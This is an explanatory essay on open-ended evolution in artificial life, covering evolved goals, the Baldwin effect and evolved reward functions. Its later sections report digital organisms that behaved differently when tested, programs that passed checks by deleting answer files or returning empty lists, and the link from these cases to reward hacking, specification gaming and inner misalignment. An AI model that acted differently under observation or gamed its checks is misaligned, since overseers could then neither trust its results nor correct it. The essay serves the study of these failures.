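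After Geb passed the test, Channon looked for flaws in it. Over millions of steps, the shadow drifts so far from the real population that it no longer shows what chance would do to that population. A single gene that never dies out can also make the mean rise for ever. His revised test reset the shadow to a copy of the real population every 1,000 steps. A gene gained a point only if it survived in the real run and disappeared from the shadow, and it lost a point in the opposite case. Channon required the median to keep rising as well as the mean. Geb passed again, although five of the 20 new runs ended in near-extinction or stagnation. Stout and Spector tried to get deliberately unlifelike systems through the revised test and failed.

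Other critics doubted that passing the test meant much. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley had earlier built a series of toy models, the last of which reportedly showed unbounded activity. The models were so unimpressive that Maley concluded the definition must be missing something. Channon rejected the example because one model produced less new activity than its shadow and another had lower mean activity. In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues pointed out that the median also has a weakness, because it rises forever if selection preserves just over half of the genes unchanged, even if the remaining genes show only bounded evolution.

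Another problem is choosing which components to count. The computer scientist David Ackley objected that researchers who make this choice in advance will miss the appearance of a new kind of individual, such as the first multicellular organism. Bedau and colleagues had already argued that such a large change would probably also show up in the statistics for cells.

Channon's results are good evidence that Geb's agents kept acquiring useful genes, but they don't show that the agents kept doing new things. After the first few species, the evolved networks were too complicated for Channon to understand, and he could no longer identify new behaviours by watching.

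### From one test to several kinds of open-endedness

Dolson and colleagues thought that most attempts to sort systems into open-ended and not open-ended had been unproductive. They proposed four measures that researchers could use to compare one set of conditions with another. In place of a shadow, their MODES method uses a simple filter, which keeps a component only if it still has descendants after a set number of generations. The measures apply to the components that pass:

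- Change is the number that were not in the previous sample.
- Novelty is the number that were not in any earlier sample.
- Complexity is the largest number of informative sites in any one genome. A site is informative if removing it, or replacing it with a blank, lowers fitness.
- Ecology is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of type i. It is 0 when there is only one type and 2 when four types are equally common.

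Distinguishing change from novelty was useful in a test on strings of 20 bits. When the researchers penalised common genotypes, change stayed high but novelty almost disappeared. The population was probably cycling through genotypes it had already found.

In their 2016 overview, which came out of a workshop in York, Taylor and colleagues also moved away from a single test. They separated the visible signs of open-endedness from the mechanisms that might cause them, and divided the signs into two groups. The first was continuing adaptive novelty, which included new adaptations, new kinds of entity, improvements in the ability to evolve, and major transitions. In a major transition, things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit, as cells did in animals. The second was growing complexity, either of the organisms or of their interactions.

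In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Packard, Bedau and colleagues replaced these overlapping categories with four: interesting new entities and interactions, the evolution of evolvability, major transitions, and changes in meaning, such as shifts in how people use tags on a photo-sharing site. They admitted that "interesting" was vague and subjective, and that they had not agreed on the best way to divide the subject. Edward Hughes and colleagues later made the observer part of the definition of open-endedness.

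Arend Hintze's paper in the same journal issue showed why the word "interesting" was hard to drop. In his model, every agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a genome of symbols for left, right and forward. It earns points for each square it crosses, but fewer if many others have crossed the same square. The complexity of the genomes, measured by how far a standard program could compress them, grew exponentially, and so did the differences between runs. Hintze claimed that the model met every published requirement for open-ended evolution, although it produced only longer and more varied walks. He concluded that researchers should look for better definitions of complexity and diversity instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

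Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, argued that Hintze's model did not meet Taylor's requirements and that Hintze had addressed a different question. Tierra had also produced complex and diverse organisms, and people began to study open-endedness because it then stopped producing novelty. Taylor's requirements are that an open-ended system keep exploring the forms available to it and also find "door-opening" forms that make new kinds possible. Hintze's agents explored an endless supply of paths, but no path allowed them to do anything other than walk.

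Taylor's distinction identifies what the model lacks, but the older definitions remain inadequate. If compressed length and variety can grow indefinitely in a world of walkers, neither is enough to establish open-endedness. Measuring door-opening also requires deciding which forms count as a new kind, and that again takes judgement about what is interesting.

### Poor environments

According to Standish, the usual explanation for the plateau in Tierra and Avida was that organisms quickly used up the possibilities of a simple world. Experiments by Dolson and colleagues partly support this. The team ran Avida populations in an empty environment, where organisms could gain only by copying themselves more efficiently, and in one that rewarded nine logic functions. Complexity rose rapidly in the empty environment, fell as simpler programs took over, and then levelled out, while in the environment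 with nine functions it kept rising. But novelty gradually declined in Avida, presumably because useful mutations became harder to find, and any list of rewarded functions is finite.

Ray tried to avoid using a list by running Tierra across a network of real computers, which he hoped would provide a naturally complicated environment. According to Standish, organisms with several cell types survived there despite mutation, but their complexity did not grow.

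Lenski's bacteria count against the simplest version of this explanation. They live in flasks of plain growth medium, yet their fitness was still rising after tens of thousands of generations, along a curve with no upper limit. In one population, two types came to coexist by specialising in different resources, with one feeding partly on substances the other released. Organisms can therefore become part of one another's environment and create opportunities the experimenter did not supply. A plain environment might still be too poor for digital organisms, because bacteria start with a far richer chemistry.

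Lisa Soros tested a version of this idea in Chromaria, a world of coloured circles. A circle can reproduce only if it finds a place that matches its colour, and settling there changes the colours that later circles encounter. Soros ran controls that each removed one condition: the requirement to find a match, the ability of new types to create new places to match, or the circles' control over where they settled. According to Dolson and colleagues, the results strongly suggested that Chromaria needed all three to keep producing change and novelty. The results don't show whether other systems need them, and having all three may not be sufficient.

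### Rigid codes and fixed physics

Taylor blamed the limits of Hintze's model partly on its genetic code, in which a gene for "left" can only make the agent turn left. He contrasted this with the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in a simulated physical world in 1994. A gene's effect there depends on how the body moves and what it pushes against, so evolution can find uses for the gene that nobody specified in advance. Taylor's explanation is plausible, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that the genetic code is responsible.

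Taylor had also argued that a process, such as copying, can evolve only if it takes place within the simulated world. In experiments by Cicala and colleagues, some programs had to evolve copying and others had it built in. Making copying evolvable increased the variety of evolutionary histories and reduced performance, but it did not lead the programs to problems beyond those in the experiment.

Digital evolution may have stopped producing novelty because the laws of simulated worlds allow too few kinds of thing to form. This explanation is more promising than blaming the laws for being fixed, as some researchers do, because the laws of nature do not seem to change either. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues made the basic units of a simulation more complex, and the simulated molecules then assembled into structures that themselves assembled into larger ones. These structures did not reproduce,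 so the result concerns self-assembly, not evolution. Rasmussen also warned that adding complexity carelessly tends to produce "black tar".

Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry goes further because it includes selection. A fixed formula assigns a fitness value to a single element or any group of neighbouring elements, so the number of possibilities increases sharply whenever elements combine. Fit groups did evolve, but the formula is arbitrary, and a high score does not mean that a group can do anything.

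Researchers can sometimes trace a plateau to one rule. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* does this for Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem. When a species mutates in Ecolab, the new species has roughly as many connections to other species as its parent had, which keeps diversity bounded. Diversity could grow without limit only if evolution gradually reduced these connections.

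### Small worlds and too little computing

At the York workshop, some participants suggested that artificial life systems might need more time and larger worlds, while others thought they lacked some essential mechanism. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon tested the first possibility by relaxing two of Geb's limits. He enlarged the world from 10 squares on a side to 80, which raised the maximum population from 100 to 6,400. He also raised the limit on neurons per agent from 20 to 160. He ran each combination of world size and neuron limit 20 times and counted the different genes that shaped the network of the most complex agent.

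When Channon raised the limit on only the size of the world or only the size of the agents, complexity levelled off. When he raised both together, complexity kept increasing over the whole range he tested, so these limits had been restricting it in Geb. But the growth was only logarithmic, so each doubling of the limits added about the same amount of complexity. If each doubling adds one gene, adding ten genes requires limits about a thousand times higher, and some of Channon's runs already took years.

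*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites this result as evidence that limited computing power is at least part of the problem. Single processors have gained little speed since the early 2000s, so larger worlds have to run on many processors. But more computing power does not help much where there is little to discover. When Dolson and colleagues increased Avida's population from 500 to 2,000, the rate of change stayed almost the same in the empty environment and rose slightly in the one with nine functions.

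How a population is arranged can matter even when its size stays the same. In experiments by Cicala and colleagues, programs solved the harder polynomials only when solutions could spread from one grid to another.

Guillaume Beslon, a speaker at the York workshop, argued that major transitions in biology cannot go on for ever because individuals at each higher level form smaller populations, in which useful mutations are less likely to spread. He thought computer simulations might avoid this limit, but Ackley extended the argument to any finite system, where successive transitions produce larger and slower individuals until the population is a single individual that lives for ever.

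Dolson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers agreed they were not close to building a fully open-ended system. In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), Borg, Buskell and colleagues still counted the struggle to build one among the subject's two basic problems. The other was that researchers had only one example, genetic evolution, to draw on. Borg and colleagues proposed human culture as a second example because they thought it had been bounded before it became open-ended. In the 2026 experiments by Cicala and colleagues, people still chose the problems the programs faced, so the programs could not create new ones for one another.

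## How evolution gave simulated agents their own goals

Natural selection depends on how many descendants an organism leaves, a result that comes too late for the organism to learn from. An animal that learns needs some signal during its life of whether things are going well or badly. Pain and sweetness are such signals, and animals inherit a dislike of pain and a liking for sweetness, but the programs in Tierra had nothing comparable.

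Around 1990, some artificial life researchers gave their agents an internal signal and let selection determine what would raise or lower it. The result was an evolved goal, meaning an internal standard of good and bad set by selection rather than by a programmer.

### Ackley and Littman's agents

David Ackley and Michael Littman described the best-known example in 1991, in the proceedings of the second artificial life workshop. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) explains that the agents move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. The simulation has no fitness function. An agent reproduces once it has stored enough energy, by copying its genes with mutations, and two agents close together can also mix their genes. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or a predator kills it.

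Each agent has two small neural networks, which multiply what the agent senses by a set of weights to produce an output. The evaluation network outputs a number that represents how good the agent's situation is. The agent inherits this network's weights, which stay the same for life. The action network selects a move to one of the four neighbouring squares. The genes supply only this network's starting weights, which change as the agent learns.

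Learning takes place at every time step:

1. The evaluation network produces a number for the current situation.
2. The agent compares it with the number from the step before.
3. If the number has risen, the learning rule changes the action network so that the last move becomes more likely in similar situations. If it has fallen, the move becomes less likely.
4. The updated action network selects the next move.

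Suppose one agent inherits an evaluation network whose output rises near plants, while a mutation in its sibling makes the output rise near predators. Both may learn well by the same rule, but the first learns to walk towards food and the second towards predators. The second agent probably leaves no offspring, so its evaluation weights disappear with it. Over many generations, the surviving evaluation networks tend to be those that steer learning towards behaviour that keeps agents alive.

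Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They had to choose many of the settings themselves because the 1991 paper gave few of them. Their grid is 100 by 100 squares. Agents see four squares in each direction, and predators see six. A full energy store lasts an agent about 330 moves, and eating one plant fills it. Ten attacks by a predator kill a healthy agent. An agent in a tree is invisible to predators but cannot eat until it climbs down.

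### Which populations lasted longest

Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long each kind of population took to die out, averaged over many runs. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The original study also included two kinds of population that did neither, one with fixed random weights and one that moved at random.

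The learning-only populations lasted nearly as long as the longest-lived ones, even though selection could not improve their evaluation networks. This makes it harder to credit the evolved goals for how long populations survived.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo found a similar pattern when they ran each kind of population 4,000 times:

| Population | Learns | Evolves | Mean survival (steps) |
|---|---|---|---:|
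| Learning and evolution | yes | yes | 1,075 |
| Learning only | yes | no | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | no | no | 905 |
| Random movement | no | no | 864 |
| Evolution only | no | yes | 837 |

Populations that both learned and evolved lasted about 60 steps, or 6%, longer than those that only learned. Populations that only evolved did slightly worse than those that moved at random. The researchers stopped every run at 2,000 steps, when 12% of the populations that both learned and evolved were still alive. Runs this short allow few generations of selection. The design of the agent's controller made a larger difference. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, populations that learned and evolved lasted 1,277 steps on average. Those that only learned averaged 1,149 steps, more than the average for any type of population with neural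 networks.

### How the inherited goals changed

The better evidence that selection shaped the agents' goals comes from their genes. A gene that hardly varies across a population usually matters, because selection removes individuals in which a mutation has damaged it. Ackley and Littman therefore measured how much the genes for approaching food varied in populations that both learned and evolved.

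Mitchell and Forrest report that early in a run, the evaluation genes that made being near food "good" stayed fairly constant, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied more. In later generations, the action genes were more constant and the evaluation genes varied. Ackley and Littman interpreted this to mean that early agents had to learn to approach food, and could do so only if they inherited the evaluation that food was good. Their descendants, they thought, were born with a tendency to approach food, so that evaluation mattered less.

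They also described an effect they called shielding. If an agent's inborn behaviour is good enough, a badly adapted evaluation network does the agent little harm, so selection no longer removes the bad network. The goal can then decay while the behaviour agents once learned from it persists.

These are the study's most interesting claims, but there is little evidence for them. Mitchell and Forrest noted in 1993 that nobody had completely analysed the first effect or measured its strength. The original paper contains no statistical tests, and Ackley and Littman released no code with it. The long-run effects appeared in runs of more than three million steps, so the 2026 reconstruction, which was limited to 2,000 steps, was too short to test them.

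### How learning guides evolution

Ackley and Littman interpreted the shift from learned to inborn behaviour as an example of the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Organisms do not pass on what they learn. But if learning a useful behaviour keeps them alive, ordinary mutation and selection have more time to produce descendants that are born with that behaviour.

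*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) had already shown how large the effect could be in a deliberately extreme case. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, which is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations is right. A network with 19 correct connections is as useless as one with none, so selection cannot favor networks that are closer to the right combination.

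Hinton and Nowlan let each gene take one of three forms. A 1 means that a connection is present, a 0 means that it is absent, and a question mark leaves the setting to learning. The organism learns by trying random settings for its question marks up to 1,000 times, stopping if it finds the right combination. The sooner it succeeds, the fitter it is. An organism with any wrong fixed setting can never succeed.

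Suppose an organism has k question marks and all its other settings are right. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the chance of success within 1,000 guesses is

1 − (1 − 1/2ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰

| Question marks (k) | Combinations to guess among | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% |

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning means that each correct setting in the genes improves an organism's chances of reproducing, so selection can accumulate correct settings one by one. Their populations found the solution after far fewer than a million organisms, whereas evolution without learning never found it. In Avida, rewards for simpler functions similarly helped organisms evolve the "equals" function in steps.

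The search needs fewer organisms but not fewer guesses, since about 1,050 organisms that used all their guesses would make as many attempts as there are combinations. Hinton and Nowlan argued that a guess is much faster and uses far fewer resources than producing a new organism, and is almost as useful to the search.

Learning also weakens selection once few question marks are left. An organism with three question marks needs eight guesses on average, and replacing one of them with the correct setting saves only four guesses out of a possible 1,000. The last few question marks therefore tend to remain. Mitchell and Forrest made the more general point that if a behaviour is too easy to learn, there is little selection pressure for it to become inborn.

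Hinton and Nowlan's simulation works only if its organisms can recognise the right network when they find it. In a footnote, they noted that this ability must come before the Baldwin effect, and that some inborn traits may therefore once have been "behavioral goals of the organism's ancestors". Four years later, Ackley and Littman reported what looked like an example, in agents that first valued food and later approached it by instinct. Hinton and Nowlan had cited Ackley's doctoral thesis and thanked him for discussions.

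It is unclear how often the Baldwin effect matters outside such models. Hinton and Nowlan themselves said it is of little interest where evolution already has a gradual path to follow. In *Learning and evolution* (2023), Pagliuca wrote that after more than three decades researchers still did not agree on how learning and evolution affect each other. Pagliuca found that combining them helped only under specific conditions, such as the right use of noise. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) compared six combinations of learning and inheritance by subjecting simulated populations to a 97% shock. None recovered to the target size, so the experiment could not show whether learning made any of them more resilient.

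### PolyWorld: survival without a written goal

Larry Yaeger complained in 1987 that programmers had to specify too much in advance. In the early 1990s he built PolyWorld, a simulated world whose agents have no evaluation network. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes this world as a flat plain where food grows and coloured polygons move about. Each organism sees a small picture of the world from its own position. Its neural network controls a handful of basic actions, including eating, mating, fighting, moving and turning. Every action uses energy, as does the network's activity. Organisms can restore their energy by eating plants or one another.

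Yaeger's PolyWorld organisms also learn, but unlike Ackley and Littman's, they use Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when they are active together. The rule needs no signal that anything has gone well or badly. Genes set the size of the organism's body, the layout of its network and the speed at which connections change. If an organism regularly seeks food, an observer may say that food is its goal, but no component of the organism represents that goal separately from the network that controls its movements.

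The experimenter's goals still played a part in some PolyWorld runs. Organisms with random genes often cannot keep a population going, so PolyWorld starts with a temporary fitness function when needed. The function rewards eating, mating, moving, living a full life and dying with energy to spare, and the computer breeds new organisms from the highest scorers. Once births alone can maintain the population, selection depends only on survival. Some runs reached this stage without the fitness function, and others never reached it.

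Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues returned to this approach on modern hardware in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). Their agents have no explicit rewards or learning objectives and change only through reproduction, mutation and selection. The agents also alter the environment they and their descendants live in.

### The best reward for a limited agent

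The idea of an inherited evaluation also entered reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and an engineer normally writes the rule that sets it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked what rule evolution would favour. They said Ackley and Littman's study had similar aims to theirs, but criticised it for lacking a theoretical framework.

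Singh and colleagues separated the reward, which guides learning during a life, from fitness, which measures how well the whole life went. Take a particular agent, a set R of possible reward rules and a range of environments. Let h be the complete history of the agent's life when it learns from reward rule r, and let F(h) be the fitness of that life. The optimal reward is

r* = the r in R that gives the highest average F(h) across the environments

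The definition applies to a particular agent with its own way of learning and a limited lifetime, so a different agent in the same environments may do best with a different reward.

One experiment takes place in a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions change from one life to the next. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step and adds one point to its fitness. Drinking adds no points, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

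The obvious reward rule would pay the agent for eating and ignore thirst. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rules, each giving a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lives of 75,000 steps. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent did best when it received an extra penalty of 0.04 for each step it was thirsty, although the fitness function does not include thirst. Every reward rule that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty. Too large a penalty was harmful because the agent then focused on avoiding thirst and seldom ate.

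The penalty for thirst works because it gives the agent an immediate signal. If only eating brings a reward, the agent has to discover that drinking now makes it possible to eat many steps later, on the other side of a barrier. The learning method would in theory work this out with unlimited experience, but the penalty helps when the agent has only 75,000 steps. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed this into advice for designers, who can sometimes get more of what they want from a limited agent by giving it a goal that differs from their own.

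In a second experiment, the best reward made opening boxes attractive even though the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life. Agents with this reward spent that time opening boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Psychologists would call this behaviour intrinsically motivated, meaning the agent does it for its own sake.

Neither experiment involved evolution. Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness function themselves and found the best reward by testing every candidate on a list. Their results show which rewards selection would favour if they arose, but not how likely they would be to arise.

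### Goals fitted to one world

The dislike of thirst is a proxy. It raises fitness because a thirsty agent could not eat in any environment the researchers used. If they changed that rule, the same agent would keep walking back and forth to the water and lose time it could have spent eating. Singh and colleagues distinguished between the inherited reward, which captures what stays the same across lifetimes, such as the need for water, and learning, which captures what varies, such as where the water is. An agent can therefore adjust when the water moves, but its reward does not change when it no longer needs water to eat.

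The same applies to Ackley and Littman's agents, whose evaluation networks cannot change during life. If the plants became poisonous, the agents would keep learning better ways to reach them until selection replaced the evaluation networks, which would take generations. AI safety researchers later used the term "inner misalignment" for a gap between the objective used to select an agent and the goal it comes to pursue, often citing human evolution as an example.

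Some researchers have tried letting agents' goals change during their lifetimes. In the simulated ecosystem of *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), agents update their own reward functions as conditions change. The population gave up a behaviour that its rewards had at first encouraged but which proved harmful.

It is doubtful that any of these agents had goals in the sense that people do. A person who wants food can imagine a meal that is out of sight, plan how to get it, and try another way if the first one fails. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network computes a weighted sum of what the agent senses at that moment. It does not represent the future, and "being near food is good" is the researchers' interpretation of a few of its weights. The network does resemble a goal in that it stays fixed while the agent learns different ways to satisfy it. Singh and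 colleagues' agents go a little further by learning estimates of future reward, but they store separate estimates for each situation and cannot reason about a new one.

Behaviour alone is weak evidence for even this modest kind of goal. A PolyWorld organism that heads for food may have no internal sense that food is good. Late in Ackley and Littman's runs, an agent could be born with a tendency to walk towards plants even though mutations had destroyed its inherited preference for them. An observer who watched only its movements could not have distinguished it from an agent that still had the preference.

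## Digital organisms that defeated the experimenter's intentions

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's builders, found around 2000 that digital organisms can behave differently under test, which makes watching their behaviour an even poorer guide. He told Discover the story in 2005, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2020) gives the fullest account. It collects first-hand stories from researchers whose evolving programs did something unexpected.

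### The organisms that stopped copying when tested

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to study resistance to harmful mutations separately from the faster copying that Avida's task rewards bring, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up copying:

1. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred.
2. It put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself.
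3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Copying rates should then have stopped improving. They did stay level for a while, but then they began to rise.

Ofria eventually noticed that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test. Some had evolved to stop when they received those numbers, which he described to Discover as "Let's play dead." They seemed not to copy themselves in the test, so the system didn't remove them. In the main population they received other numbers and copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

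The organisms needed no concept of a test for this to happen. Suppose two mutants have the same improvement in speed, but one also happens to halt on an input used in the test. Ofria's rule deletes the mutant that doesn't halt and keeps the one that does. Over many mutants, the rule favoured any code that ran slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that organisms met in the main population. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now used the randomness of their inputs to perform the profitable tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task with probability p had a 1 − p chance of looking slow in the test and passing. Ofria tested only new mutants, so once a mutant passed, its exact copies faced no further test and the lineage could benefit for generations.

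Ofria finally succeeded by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked copying rates along each lineage and removed any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors, so code could no longer gain anything by distinguishing a test from ordinary life.

The story depends on Ofria's account, and Lehman and colleagues do not give the evolved code or say how many runs it happened in. Still, the mechanism is believable, and some of Cicala and colleagues' programs evolved a similar trick.

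### Badly chosen measures

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. They put Ofria's among the misspecified fitness functions. In most of the other stories in that group, the experimenter measured the wrong thing, but Ofria measured copying speed, which was what he cared about. His mistake was to measure it under conditions that differed from the organisms' normal ones.

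Karl Sims's virtual creatures are the best-known example. He evolved both their bodies, which were made of connected blocks, and the small neural networks that drove their joints. To get creatures that could move over land, Sims scored their average speed along the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, tall, rigid bodies evolved that gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to get further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he began scoring it.

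A corrected measure can have its own loophole. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became motionless towers. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground, and some results improved almost tenfold. The creatures behind these results had a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

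GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and its fitness function is the number of tests a program passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the researchers compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

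The broken sorting program is easier to detect than Ofria's organisms. It returns an empty list to everyone, so its first user will notice the fault, and a test that also checks for the original numbers will eliminate it. Ofria's organisms would have kept passing his original test no matter how often he repeated it.

Selection acts on everything that affects reproduction, not only the experimenter's score, so experiments could go wrong even when the score was not at fault. Researchers who evolved computer programs found that the programs kept growing, until testing them took so long that the work slowed severely. Most of the extra code did nothing, but it made random changes less likely to damage the working parts, so programs with a lot of it had more undamaged offspring. For a similar reason, when researchers let the mutation rate evolve, mutation stopped altogether. Most mutations are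 harmful, so this helped in the short run, but it also ended any further adaptation.

### Exploited bugs and real discoveries

Sometimes the measure was reasonable and the simulated world was faulty. Lehman and colleagues describe several such cases:

| System | Flaw | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimming creatures | Errors in calculating fast motion added up | Small body parts that twitched rapidly and drove the creature at impossible speeds |
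| Soft robots | Bodies with few cells got longer, cruder time steps | Tiny bodies that sank into the floor between steps and were thrown back out |
| Brakes for landing aircraft | Very large forces overflowed and counted as zero | Brakes that applied enormous force and got perfect scores |
| Five-in-a-row players | Opponents enlarged their stored board to fit any move | Moves so far away that opponents ran out of memory and crashed |

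These failures often helped researchers by revealing errors they had not suspected, but fixing one error did not always help. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

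Other surprises were good solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, looking for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Babak Hodjat's team found a solution to a logic problem, but the solution seemed to have too few rules to work, so they suspected a bug in the scoring. They tested it on every possible case and it was always right. The order in which the system evaluated the rules performed part of the computation.

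Both teams had to investigate to find out which kind of surprise they had, and sometimes the answer depends on what the experimenter wanted. One group disabled a robot's gripper to see how it would move a box without grasping it. The arm evolved to hit the box so that the fingers were forced open and could grip it. This would be an excellent result for an engineer with a damaged robot, but it spoiled the experiment. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that passed his test by distinguishing two signals perfectly, but it would have been useless as a product because it worked only on one particular chip and at the temperature of his laboratory.

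### Surprise and unpredictability

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what someone expected. Surprise therefore depends on the experimenter as well as on the system. Variation between runs is a separate matter, which researchers can measure by repeating the run.

Ofria had a surprise of this repeatable kind. In the original "equals" experiment, fewer than half of the populations had succeeded. He repeated it with a limited supply of the numbers that organisms process, which allowed several types of organism to coexist. Every population then evolved "equals", taking about a fifth as long. "It just floored me," he told Discover. The result in Sims's falling creatures may have been just as repeatable, since a tall body is much easier to evolve than a working set of legs.

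The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether life would turn out the same if its history could be replayed from the beginning. Blount and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, distinguish two ways to test this on a small scale. Researchers can start identical populations under the same conditions, or give populations different histories before moving them to a common environment.

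In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam (1998) ran Cosmos, a system similar to Tierra, 19 times with the same ancestors and settings, changing only the random seed. Each run held up to 800 programs and lasted 300,000 time steps. They compared every pair of runs at ten points, on measures such as program length, copying time and diversity.

Taylor and Hallam found that, on a typical measure, each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others. But when they compared how much the measures changed from one point to the next, the differences almost disappeared. The runs were evolving in much the same way, and small early differences had added up to different outcomes. Because an early lead tends to last, the ten points from one run are not independent, which makes significant differences easier to find.

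Taylor and Hallam drew a practical rule from the result. If a repeat run has at most a two-thirds chance of resembling the original, the chance that n repeats all resemble it is at most (2/3)ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 8, so an experimenter should do at least nine runs, including the first. Nine runs will probably reveal a common alternative but can easily miss a rare one. An outcome that occurs in one run in 100 needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing. Taylor and Hallam also warned that contingency might play a different role in a richer ecology, because Cosmos programs could not read one another's code and so interacted very little.

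Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, studied what happens when populations that evolved in one environment move to another. In such experiments, adaptation is the change that populations share, history is the difference that remains from their earlier evolution, and chance is the variation among copies of the same population. Their populations adapted quickly, but history still had a significant effect on fitness. Adaptation was slower and history had a larger effect when the new environment was similar to the old one than when it was very different.

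An experimenter may therefore be able to predict the general direction of a run but not the details. Ofria's rule gave a large advantage to any organism that could evade it, so he might have expected some evasion. He would have found it much harder to guess that the organisms would evade it by using his input numbers, and later by using chance.

The stories do not show how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose the best from 90 submissions. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred, and researchers had probably forgotten many in which something did. Researchers also usually publish only the final, successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues inferred from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common in digital evolution, and many practitioners would agree, but the rate could be one run in three or one in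 3,000. They suggested surveying researchers, which would measure how often people are surprised, but finding the rate of a particular failure requires counting runs, as in the "equals" experiment.

### How the stories became examples of specification gaming

The spread of these stories into AI safety research is unusually well documented. In the collection itself, Lehman and colleagues compared misspecified fitness functions to "reward hacking", in which an AI system obtains reward in ways its designers did not intend, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda.

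In April 2018, a month after the collection appeared, the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna merged several scattered lists of misbehaving systems into one spreadsheet. Krakovna's blog post about the spreadsheet linked to the collection in its first sentence. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later copy of the spreadsheet, has 62 entries. Fourteen credit Lehman and colleagues, including those on the falling creatures, the empty list and Ofria's organisms. At least one artificial life case came instead from an anonymous contributor, who submitted the example of a species from Yaeger's PolyWorld, in a simulation where giving birth used no energy. Its members moved little and lived mostly by mating and eating their young.

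*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to turn the block upside down. Krcah's jumping creatures had found nearly the same trick about ten years earlier. The arm learned by reinforcement and the creatures evolved, so the loophole came from how success was measured rather than from a particular search method.

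Krakovna and colleagues also argued that simulator bugs matter outside simulations, because a bug is one case of a designer's false assumption, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. For example, the designer of a traffic management system may assume that the road network's software has no security holes. Krakovna and colleagues accepted that unwanted tricks and welcome inventions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate them.

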